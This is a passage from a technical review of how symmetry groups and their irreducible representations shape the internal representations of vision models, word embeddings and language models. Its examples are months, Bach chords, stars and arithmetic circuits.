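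The first comparison is good evidence for approximate shift equivariance, at least in the features the classifier uses. The drop for rotations is harder to interpret because the procedure restores the positions but not the channels, so even a perfect bank of rotated edge detectors could fail the test. Fitting a channel map, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, would be necessary to find out whether DINOv2 has lost the information or only rearranged it.

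A classifier can also recognize rotations from features that don't follow a linear rule. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests the layers of ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on mental rotation problems. For images of text, all four models have the relevant information in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 still have it in their final layers.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) comes closer to testing for irreps. It uses 360 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character as inputs to ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2-S. The choice of character matters because a round zero would add its own symmetries to the network's.

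A single character still isn't enough to establish a linear action. DINOv2-S has 384 features, so 360 points can be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix moves each point to the next regardless of what the network has learned. To establish a linear action, the same matrix would have to work for other images.

For rotations by 90 degrees, which move pixels without blurring them, one could test the irreps directly. Let r be the rotation and, for k from 0 to 3, define

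f_k(x) = ¼ Σ_m i^(−km) φ(r^m x), with m from 0 to 3.

Every layer has such components, whether or not it is equivariant. But in a layer with an orthogonal action, f_k(x) and f_l(y) are perpendicular for different frequencies k and l, even when x and y are different images. Measuring how far trained and untrained networks depart from this would indicate whether the trained network keeps the irreps in separate directions.

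### Inputs unlike the training data

A group action has to work on every input, but most measurements of equivariance average over images similar to the training data. The theorem that derives irreps from an invariant network also assumes invariance on all inputs. Approximate equivariance on photographs doesn't guarantee either condition.

Gruver and colleagues found that models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. With suitable training data, a general model can still do well on a symmetric task. A pretrained transformer they fine-tuned on rotated digits had an error rate of 1.14 percent, compared with 0.68 to 2.28 percent for networks with built-in rotation symmetry. But the test digits came from the same distribution as the training digits.

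Gerken and Kessel study ensembles, in which networks with different random starting weights train on the same data and their outputs are averaged. They prove that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including unfamiliar ones, provided that the training data include every transformed copy of each example. The proof covers finite groups and squared-error loss.

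In this limit, the average output after training time t is

f_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y,

where X and Y are the training images and labels, η is the learning rate and Θ is a kernel that measures the similarity between inputs. For fully connected networks, rotating both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged. Rotating x therefore has the same effect as permuting the training images. Because the training set is complete, this permutation commutes with Θ, as in the argument for symmetric similarity matrices. It then reaches the labels Y, which stay the same if rotated copies share a label. The output for the rotated image therefore equals the original output, even if x looks nothing like the training data.

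Finite ensembles come close to this result. Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotated copies, including the original, that received the same prediction.

| Rotations in the group | Single network with augmentation | Ensemble of 100 | Network with built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
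| 4 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.72 | 7.71 |
| 16 | 12.77 | 15.24 | 15.08 |

The built-in symmetry is imperfect for 8 and 16 rotations because rotating a pixel grid by these angles requires interpolation.

In another experiment, networks predicted the energy of a 5 by 5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, individual networks' predictions varied across the rotations by 82 percent of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8 percent for large ensembles of wide networks. Averaging the predictions cancels the individual networks' deviations, so the ensemble can be almost exactly invariant even if no network in it has features that transform by a group representation.

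## Word families whose text statistics are symmetric

A photograph can be rotated directly, but for words the corresponding operation is a substitution, such as replacing every month in a text with the next one. The statistics of a large body of text are symmetric if this substitution would leave them roughly unchanged.

### From co-occurrence to coordinates

Word embedding models such as word2vec give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. They learn these vectors entirely from which words occur near one another. Let P_xy be the probability that words x and y occur together within a short stretch of text, and let P_x and P_y be the frequencies of the two words. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* compares the actual rate with the rate expected if the words were independent:

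M*_xy = (P_xy − P_x P_y) / [½(P_xy + P_x P_y)].

An entry is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 when they never occur together. The comparison accounts for each word's frequency, so a common month name and a rare one can have the same entries.

Karkada and colleagues build on a 2025 result that training word2vec is roughly the same as choosing word vectors whose inner products match M* as closely as possible. If the rows of W are the word vectors, this means minimizing ‖WWᵀ − M*‖². The best solution in d dimensions keeps the d largest positive eigenvalues of M* and turns their eigenvectors into coordinates, as for the four items on a square, so a symmetry of M* carries over to the embeddings.

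The match is approximate for Wikipedia, where M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The inner products of one set of real vectors can't reproduce negative eigenvalues, but word2vec usually learns two vectors per word, in which case the size of each component depends on the eigenvalue's absolute value. Karkada and colleagues report that their predictions usually get the overall scale of the embeddings wrong but the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves right.

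### Why the months form a circle in order

The symmetry argument says that months with shift-invariant statistics lie on circles, but not which circle is largest. Karkada and colleagues measured M* on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that the entries for two months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If σ is the length of this decay in half-years, the circle with frequency k has a radius proportional to

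√(2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²)).

The radius shrinks as k grows, so the largest circle is k = 1, which the months go round once a year. A plot of the two main components therefore shows the months in calendar order. The next component comes from the k = 2 circle and bends the loop up and down twice, giving it a saddle shape. The months have a similar shape in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

"May" is an exception. It lies off the circle in word embeddings because most of its occurrences are the verb. The language model also misplaces it when the prompt is just that word, but the distortion fades through the layers if the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

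Years are harder for a group-based theory to explain. The co-occurrence of two years also depends mainly on the interval between them, but the range from 1700 to 2020 has ends, so a shift moves some years out of the set. No cyclic group acts on them, so the circle's irreps don't apply. Karkada and colleagues solve for the eigenvectors directly. The components are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the range, and the years lie on an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers far more than the years around them.

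The waves also explain why researchers can read dates and places from activations with a linear map. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a few leading components give a rough estimate of the date, and each further component improves it. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced points without ends, the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r on a line and 1/√r on a map, where r is the number of components.

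### Erasing the months' own statistics

The months form a circle in the correct order even without data on how often they occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting all the month–month entries of M* to zero and computing 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months' inner products still closely matched the erased entries.

The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences that contain two months, which would be a different intervention. Deleting those sentences would push the entries towards −2 instead of 0 and also change how often months occur with other words.

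The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word i has a preferred time of year t_i, and that its frequency at time t is its average frequency multiplied by 1 + g(t − t_i), where g is the same function for every word. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year gives

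P_ij / (P_i P_j) = 1 + average over t of g(t − t_i)·g(t − t_j).

The right-hand side depends only on t_i − t_j, so the whole seasonal vocabulary has the symmetry if its preferred times cover the year evenly. The eigenvalues of its yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 144 entries. The Davis–Kahan bound therefore implies that changing those entries barely moves the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with as many dimensions as words would still reproduce the zeros, but one with fewer dimensions can capture only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix.

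A small experiment supports this explanation. With the month–month entries still at zero, ten strongly seasonal words together with the twelve months were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings aligned with the months' circle, so it is unsurprising that these words contain the circle, but it is informative that so few were enough to recover it.

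### Coordinates as matrix entries

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from cyclic shifts to any finite group, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of space. If n words correspond one to one to the elements of a group that preserves M*, the coordinates of the word for element g are, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole embedding,

√(λd/n) · ρ(g)_as,

where ρ is an irrep of dimension d, written in a basis that depends on the text, and a and s number the rows and columns of its matrix. Each column traces one of the orbits derived earlier for groups in which order matters, and the text sets its size through λ. An embedding with few dimensions drops the columns with small λ.

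When words correspond to points on a sphere, each irrep contributes one column for every independent vector that a point's stabilizer leaves fixed. The rotations of space have one irrep of each odd dimension (1, 3, 5, 7 and so on). A point's stabilizer consists of the rotations about the axis through it, and these fix exactly one direction in each irrep. The embedding therefore contains each irrep at most once, and its coordinates are spherical harmonics. There are 2ℓ + 1 of these for each degree ℓ. The three of degree 1 are the point's x, y and z coordinates, and those of degree 2 include xy and x² − y².

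If a word family's text statistics are symmetric, the geometry follows from the earlier argument about symmetric similarity matrices, so experiments mainly have to test whether the statistics are symmetric. For months and chords, Storan and colleagues compute one set of embeddings from M* and another from its average over the group, without training a model. They then align the two sets and measure the cosine between each word's two vectors. A high cosine means that the departures from symmetry are too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. Because both sets come from the same counts, it isn't a prediction about new data.

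The premise is also stronger than necessary. The theorem uses only the family's own part of M*, which is zero after Karkada and colleagues' erasure. That part alone would then predict no circle, but the circle remained.

### Months, with a shuffled baseline

The months are a check on the method. Storan and colleagues used text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, and kept an occurrence of "may" only if a nearby number or another month suggested a date. This left 3,129 of its 19,115 occurrences, which is close to the counts for the other months. The averages for each interval explained 87 percent of the variance in the entries of M*.

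With exact symmetry, the eigenvalues would come in equal pairs, but the first two were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. The main circle is therefore stretched into an ellipse about 17 percent longer than it is wide. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with the predicted 30 and 60.

Over these four dimensions, the mean cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96. With the month labels shuffled, it was 0.35, and 95 percent of shuffles stayed below 0.53. The shuffled value is well above zero because the alignment step can partly fit even wrong labels. Without the filter for "may", the cosine was 0.90.

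### Chords in Bach's chorales

We can use chords, but not months, to test the part of the theory that concerns non-commutative groups. A major or minor triad is a chord of three notes, and there are twelve of each kind, one for each starting note. If we number the notes from 0 to 11 upwards from C, C major consists of 0, 4 and 7. Transposing a chord adds the same number to every note, modulo 12. Inverting it replaces each note n by −n, which turns C major into 0, 8 and 5, the notes of F minor. Transpositions and inversions together form a group of 24 elements, the dihedral group of a twelve-sided polygon. For any two triads, exactly one element of the group takes the first to the second.

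Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 Bach chorales, 78 percent of them triads, and treated chords as words and chorales as texts. They imposed several possible symmetries on M* and measured how much of its variance each preserved.

| Assumed symmetry | Independent values | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One cycle of 24 alternating major and minor chords | 13 | 0.699 |
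| Each major chord identified with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Separate major and minor circles, one constant between them | 15 | 0.440 |
| Transposition and inversion, constant on conjugacy classes | 9 | 0.435 |

The basic moves of the PLR group swap a major chord for a minor chord that shares two of its notes. This group is also dihedral with 24 elements and leaves the same number of independent values, but it fits much worse. The good fit therefore depends on how the group acts on the chords, not just on its abstract structure. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822 either.

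Transposition alone leaves 26 values: seven for pairs of major chords (one for each interval from zero to six semitones), seven for pairs of minor chords, and twelve for mixed pairs. Inversion adds only the requirement that the two sets of seven agree, and imposing it lowers R² by 0.008. The evidence for the full group, beyond transposition, is therefore that major chords co-occur with one another in nearly the same way as minor chords do.

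With transposition symmetry alone, the major and minor chords would lie on circles in the embedding that could differ in size. With inversion symmetry as well, the two circles in each plane must have the same radius, and the text determines only the angle between them.

### The circle of fifths

The leading plane of the chord embeddings belongs almost entirely to one irrep, with an isotypic energy of 0.958 compared with about 0.17 by chance. In this irrep, a step of one semitone turns the plane by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the plane by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, with C between F and G, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The same reordering puts January between June and August when the months have frequency 5.

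Chords a fifth apart tend to occur close together in Bach's harmony, which is why this frequency is favoured over the one that would put the chords in semitone order. The group alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. In 2021, Lahnala and colleagues had already found the circle of fifths in embeddings trained on about 89,000 popular songs, so the pattern isn't limited to chorales.

The mean cosine in the leading plane was 0.98, against 0.40 for shuffled chords. It fell to 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third, as expected if errors of similar size disturb the weaker components more. Changing the width of the co-occurrence window left the planes largely the same but altered the eigenvalues.

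Storan and colleagues also fitted the matrices to half of the chorales and predicted the other half. The raw matrix, which has 300 independent values and assumes no symmetry, predicted slightly better than the symmetric versions. The symmetric version predicted best when only 12 chorales were used for fitting, and the raw matrix needed about 50 to match it. So the symmetry is a good summary when data are scarce, but it leaves out some reproducible structure in Bach's chords.

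In ChordBERT, a small transformer trained to fill in missing chords, the average activations for the 24 triads also form two interleaved circles in the order of fifths, with a mean cosine of 0.91 compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. Storan and colleagues chose the third layer because the relevant irrep was strong there, and they fitted the prediction to the activations' own inner products instead of Bach's chord counts. The result shows that this layer has the symmetry, but not that the chord counts produced it.

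### A sphere of stars

Months and chords both give circles. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) studies a family with a richer symmetry, the names of objects in the night sky. The paper tests seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, on 25 unfinished sentences such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X is one of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. No prompt mentions coordinates.

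For each layer, a linear map was fitted from the leading principal components of the activations to positions on a unit sphere. Each object's position was predicted using a map fitted to the other objects. In the best layers of six models, the map explained 65 to 85 percent of the variance, and the median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and a constellation has a radius of about 10 to 15 degrees.

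Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign in the eight leading components that the models store the sky as a flat chart. Sky catalogues list positions by two angles, like longitude and latitude, and a flat chart of these angles would place neighbouring stars far apart if they lay on either side of the line where the first angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0. The researchers also found no consistent relation between the size of an object's vector and its distance from Earth, which makes a three-dimensional map of space unlikely.

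Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the data to find out whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the activations should contain five harmonics of degree 2 and seven of degree 3 in addition to the three of degree 1, just as the months have a second circle in addition to the first.

| Model | Variance in similarity explained by angle | Variance in position explained by a linear map | Order of the harmonics |
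|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.93 | Low degrees first |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.91 | Low degrees first |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.48 | 0.90 | Low degrees first |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.87 | Nearly so |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.90 | Nearly so |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.24 | 0.84 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.63 | Scrambled |

Storan and colleagues count the first five models as clear cases. In Mistral Large 2, the degree-1 harmonics matched the best three-dimensional subspace of the first four components with a mean cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, the cosine was 0.73, compared with 0.17. The degree-2 result is more informative because Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already found the sphere.

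The last row of the table shows that successful decoding does not imply symmetry. A linear map can recover positions moderately well from gpt-oss-120b's activations, but the angle between two objects barely predicts how similar their activations are.

Adding higher spherical harmonics bends a sphere into further dimensions without tearing it, as the k = 2 wave bends the months' circle into a saddle. Storan and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they write that the representation is spherical harmonics rather than the sphere first reported.

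The block sizes are a more demanding test than the order. Any smooth dependence on sky position would tend to put slow patterns before fast ones, whereas blocks of exactly 3, 5 and 7 are characteristic of the irreps. The observed blocks don't quite match, since every model with a recognizable order has at least four components of mainly degree 1 instead of three. Storan and colleagues attribute the extra one in Mistral Large 2 to a direction that separates stars from constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had also found. The released data contain only 16 components per layer, one more than degrees 1 to 3 would fill, so any further feature of the objects displaces part of the last block.

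### Looking for the sphere in text

Connecting the sphere with text statistics requires a text whose statistics have the sphere's symmetry. Storan and colleagues started with 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which M* correlated with the cosine of the angle between objects at a significance level of 0.05. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.45. All four books guide the reader across the sky from one object to the next. Together they contain 131,000 words and 39 objects mentioned often enough to analyze.

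In the embeddings computed from these books, the objects' positions had a mean cosine of 0.55 with their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the way the books were selected favours the result. The cosine of the angle between two objects is the inner product of their positions on a unit sphere, so a book whose entries correlate with that cosine already has some degree-1 structure. The shuffled baseline leaves out the selection step, so it can't correct for this bias.

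The selection does show that some books have the required statistics. About one of the 24 books should pass the 0.05 threshold by luck, but four passed, with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Degree 2 is a fairer test of the theory because the researchers didn't select books for it directly. The mean cosine at degree 2 was 0.39, only slightly above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35.

In text8, a general text, the correlation with sky position was 0.01, although text8 mentions the objects 792 times, more than twice as often as any of the four guides. Many of these mentions are not about the sky, because names such as Algol, Peacock and Mimosa have other meanings. Frequent mentions alone are therefore not enough to produce the symmetry. This is a difficulty for an explanation of models that learn mostly from general text.

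Storan and colleagues argue that a large model is trained on far more star guides than these four. They simulated texts in which co-occurrence depended only on angle, using the relation they had fitted to the books. When the simulated texts were the same size as the books, the cosines mostly fell between 0.27 and 0.56, so the observed 0.55 is about as high as one could expect. Reaching Mistral's 0.92 would require 32 to 64 times as much text. The simulation makes sample size a plausible reason for the gap, but it assumes the symmetry that the books were meant to demonstrate.

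### From word embeddings to activations

The theorem applies to models with one vector per word, whereas a language model computes a new activation for each context. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts such as "X was named after", the sphere for the sky almost vanished from the eight leading components. A single set of co-occurrence statistics can't account for both this result and the one from the proximity prompts. Storan and colleagues refer to "effective" statistics, which for the proximity prompts would be the statistics of texts about where things are in the sky. They infer these statistics from the activations and do not measure them in the training data.

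The harmonics also don't show where the similarities came from. When asked directly, the models that could reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within one degree of their true position, far more accurately than the sphere in their activations does. A model that had memorized a star catalogue and computed its activations from the coordinates could have the same harmonics without using co-occurrence. Training two models on texts that are identical except that only one set includes star guides, with the catalogue in both, would help to separate these explanations.

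*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives some independent reason to expect activations to follow co-occurrence. It reports that a language model's attention, averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. Since attention determines which words' activations a layer mixes, this would carry the statistics into the activations layer by layer. Tokenization also affects activations. In Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into digits, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because they end in the same digits, and the strongest component for the US states separates one-token names from two-token names.

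*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) lists the symmetry of the task, along with the symmetry of the data, as a proposed origin of curved shapes in language models. It treats which shapes a model uses in its computations as a separate question.

Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics are visibly symmetric, and they expect many word families to have no such symmetry. Co-occurrence can shape the geometry of those families too. Nava and Wyart (2026) connect the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence matrix to hierarchies of concepts, in which broad categories divide into narrower ones. Irreps therefore describe only part of the link between text statistics and geometry.

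## Whether language models use group actions on concepts

A model can represent the months as points on a circle and still work out "four months after March" without rotating the representation of March. The circle can be explained by how often the names of months occur together in text, so evidence for a group action has to come from how activations change when one concept replaces another, and from whether the model uses those changes.

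A group action on a family of concepts requires that every move has an inverse, that two moves in a row make another move within the family (closure), and that each move is a single map that works for every member. For example, the step from Monday to Tuesday must follow the same rule as the step from Friday to Saturday. The calendar guarantees inverses and closure, but a model could have memorized seven separate pairs of neighbouring days instead of learning one map that works for all of them.

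*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses "group action" in a different sense. Its group consists of coordinate changes that turn a representation into an equivalent one, not moves from one concept to another.

### Fitting a map for "one day later"

For almost any seven points in a space with thousands of dimensions, some matrix sends each point to the next and returns to the start after seven applications. Finding such a matrix for the average activations of the seven days of the week therefore doesn't show that a model uses a group action, for the same reason that rotated copies of a single character can't establish a linear action in DINOv2-S. Holding out one day when fitting the matrix doesn't help if we first subtract the mean of the seven averages. The seven vectors then sum to zero, so where the matrix sends six of the days determines where it sends the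 seventh, and the prediction for the held-out day is always correct.

The test is much harder to pass in the plane of the circle. A 2 by 2 matrix has four entries, so the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday determine it, and the other five steps can test it. Seven points pass exactly only if they are the corners of a regular heptagon or a stretched copy of one. One can also fit the matrix on some sentences and test it on others. A test of closure should likewise fit the one-day and three-day matrices on different sentences, because if the one-day matrix fits seven points exactly, its cube automatically gives the right three-day steps between them.

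A good fit would not show that the model uses the map. To test that, one has to apply the map's matrix to an activation while the model is answering a question and check that the answer moves forward by one day, including from Sunday to Monday.

### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues came close to this causal test. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. Both models failed at the same sums when they were written in plain notation, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

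The researchers reduced the activations at the day's name to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying the five components.

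The inserted positions form a regular heptagon or a stretched version of one, so a single matrix moves each position to the next. The model could answer from these positions alone, but the days' own positions need not be so regular. Engels and colleagues also tried positions that no day occupies, at a hundred angles and at distances of up to twice the circle's radius. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, and a range of angles gave the same answer, so an irregular heptagon would work too.

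These interventions establish where the model stores the starting day. They leave open how later layers add two days to it.

### Numbers on a line and several circles

Numbers have a larger family of moves, since any whole number can be added to any other. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add pairs of numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74 percent of the test questions correctly. They read each layer's output as a list of scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, one layer gave higher scores to all even numbers, and many others gave higher scores to numbers close to 108.

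A Fourier transform separates these two kinds of contribution. Slow waves give the approximate size of the answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, narrow down its last digit. The feedforward layers mainly supply the slow waves, and the attention layers mainly supply the fast ones. Removing the slow waves from the attention layers or the fast waves from the feedforward layers did not reduce accuracy.

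The four fast periods correspond to frequencies 5, 4, 2 and 1 of Z_10, the group of last digits under addition. This group comes from the way people write numbers, since addition works the same in every base. The fast waves also depend on pre-training. The same network had no fast waves and was less accurate when trained from scratch on the sums alone, but it reached perfect test accuracy when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

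Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This shape is called a generalized helix because a line and one circle together would make an ordinary helix. Adding n moves the point n units along the line and turns the circle with period T by 360n/T degrees. For example, adding 3 turns the circle of last digits, which has period 10, by 108 degrees.

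These moves compose and have inverses, so they form a representation of the integers under addition. The circles are irreps, but the line doesn't split off as an irrep because the matrices that shift it are not diagonalizable. The same is true for neurons that store an animal's coordinates directly.

The helix passes a version of the held-out test, because it also fits numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when fitting it. This implies that roughly the same matrix takes each number to the next. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect on the model's answers. The step from 99 to 100 is an exception, because GPT-J's main number direction jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit.

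To test whether the model uses the helix, they inserted the fitted activation for the correct number into a prompt with a different number. The table compares the resulting rise in the correct answer's logit with the rise from inserting the whole activation or its first nine principal components.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
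| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does best on addition, subtraction and remainders, the tasks that fit its symmetry. It does worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, which stretch the number line instead of shifting it. It also does slightly worse when the model only has to repeat *a*, so some information about the number must lie outside the helix.

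In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the final position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm from modular addition. They have good evidence for the result of each stage but could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, the step that distinguishes the Clock from other ways of computing the helix for a + b. In Llama, this helix had a weaker effect than in the other two models.

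### Calendar sums in base ten

A model that can already add numbers may not need a separate method for months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

They located the calculation by training small subspaces to carry one variable each, such as the starting month, and swapping the contents of a subspace between prompts. At the final position, the starting month and the interval were both present just before the feedforward part of layer 18, and the answer was present just after it. But a circle of answer months did not appear reliably there until layers 22 to 25.

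A further experiment tested whether the model adds numbers or rotates around a circle of months. On that circle, 9 and 21 are the same point, since both mean September. Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model output different numbers for different sums, even when the months were the same. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases and never output a month. The sum was often right even when the model's original answer had been wrong. For "twenty months after October", it could compute 30 and then fail to convert it to June. Copying also worked in the other direction, and the model answered February when the result of 6 + 8 was placed in a month question.

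The circles that matter at layer 18 have decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10. February, as month 2, shares a point with 14 on the circle with period 2, but on the circle with period 10 they are at the positions for 2 and 4. The decimal circles therefore can't convert 14 into February by themselves, and Feucht and colleagues did not study the later step that does. Rotating these circles towards another sum changed the model's answers for months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, so later layers probably use other information as well.

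The layer's effect on addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of its total. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent. Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals, and in about 17 of the 28, one signal depends on the starting concept and the other on the interval. One neuron, for example, multiplies a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 by a signal for intervals that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5, so the product marks one pair of cosets. The outputs of all the neurons with period 5 add up to a vector that points towards the sum modulo 5.

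This is more detailed evidence of group structure in a calculation than the helix provides, but the group differs from the one the circle of months suggests. It also fits the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the month at its own position in early layers, so later layers could have converted the new month to a number before adding. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this remains an inference. All these studies of arithmetic used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Feucht and colleagues claim their mechanism only for Llama 3.1 8B.

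### Seven positions or a continuous ring

A circle through the seven days of the week also contains the points between them. If every rotation acted on the circle, a shift of half a day would correspond to a rotation of about 26 degrees, and a point between Monday and Tuesday would have a meaning.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between non-neighbouring days. Engels and colleagues had also found that the representation of "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards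 Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days behave as seven separate states. They repeated the steering at layer 2, which leaves more of the network to process the change. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, near the end of the network, steering changed the output more smoothly, as in the earlier experiment.

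They also looked for something that the points between days on the circle could represent. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc.

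These results are evidence against an action of all rotations but not against an action of Z_7, which needs only seven points. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet fully understand why such regions of low sensitivity form.

Their analysis of web text is more directly relevant to the single map. Across different sentences, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average. Putting all seven days into each sentence in turn and subtracting that sentence's average across the days reduced this distance to 0.23. Changing the sentence therefore shifts the activations for all seven days together and hardly rotates them.

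This supports a common rule for "one day later" if the rule applies to a day's position relative to the centre for that sentence. A rotation about one fixed centre would also rotate the shift that the sentence causes. For a typical shift of about 0.6 radii, it would miss the next day by about 0.5 radii, more than half the distance between neighbouring days.

### Analogies and relations

Word analogies are the best-known transformations between concepts. In word embeddings, king − man + woman often lies close to queen, as if adding the fixed vector woman − man changed the gender of any word. The set of words isn't closed under this translation, because adding the vector to "woman" gives a point that corresponds to no word. If the change of gender is instead treated as a swap that exchanges "man" and "woman", applying it twice returns the original word, so the swap and the identity form a group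 with two elements.

Swapping gender and swapping royalty among the words man, woman, king and queen generate the group Z_2 × Z_2, which has four one-dimensional irreps. One is constant, one changes sign with gender, one changes sign with royalty, and one is the product of those two. If the similarities among the four words have this symmetry exactly, every coordinate except the product cancels in the combination man − woman − king + queen. The analogy is therefore exact only if the product coordinate is zero. Symmetry doesn't require that, so four words can have perfect symmetry and form a tetrahedron instead of a parallelogram.

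The additional condition comes from the co-occurrence statistics. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Korchinski and colleagues derive parallelograms from co-occurrence that depends on several weakly correlated attributes. If each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence rate by its own factor, the logarithm of the rate is a sum with one term per attribute, so the product coordinate is zero.

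Some systems represent relations as elements of a group by design. RotatE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". It represents each entity as a list of complex numbers and each relation as a rotation of those numbers. Because this design guarantees rotations, along with their inverses and compositions, finding them in a trained model is no evidence that they were needed to fit the data.

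One drawback of this design is that its rotations commute, so "mother's father" and "father's mother" lead to the same point. Later systems avoid this by using rotations in three dimensions or the symmetries of a polygon, for which the order matters. Another drawback is that rotations are reversible. If "born in" is an exact rotation, its inverse takes a city to a single point, so everyone born in that city would need the same vector.

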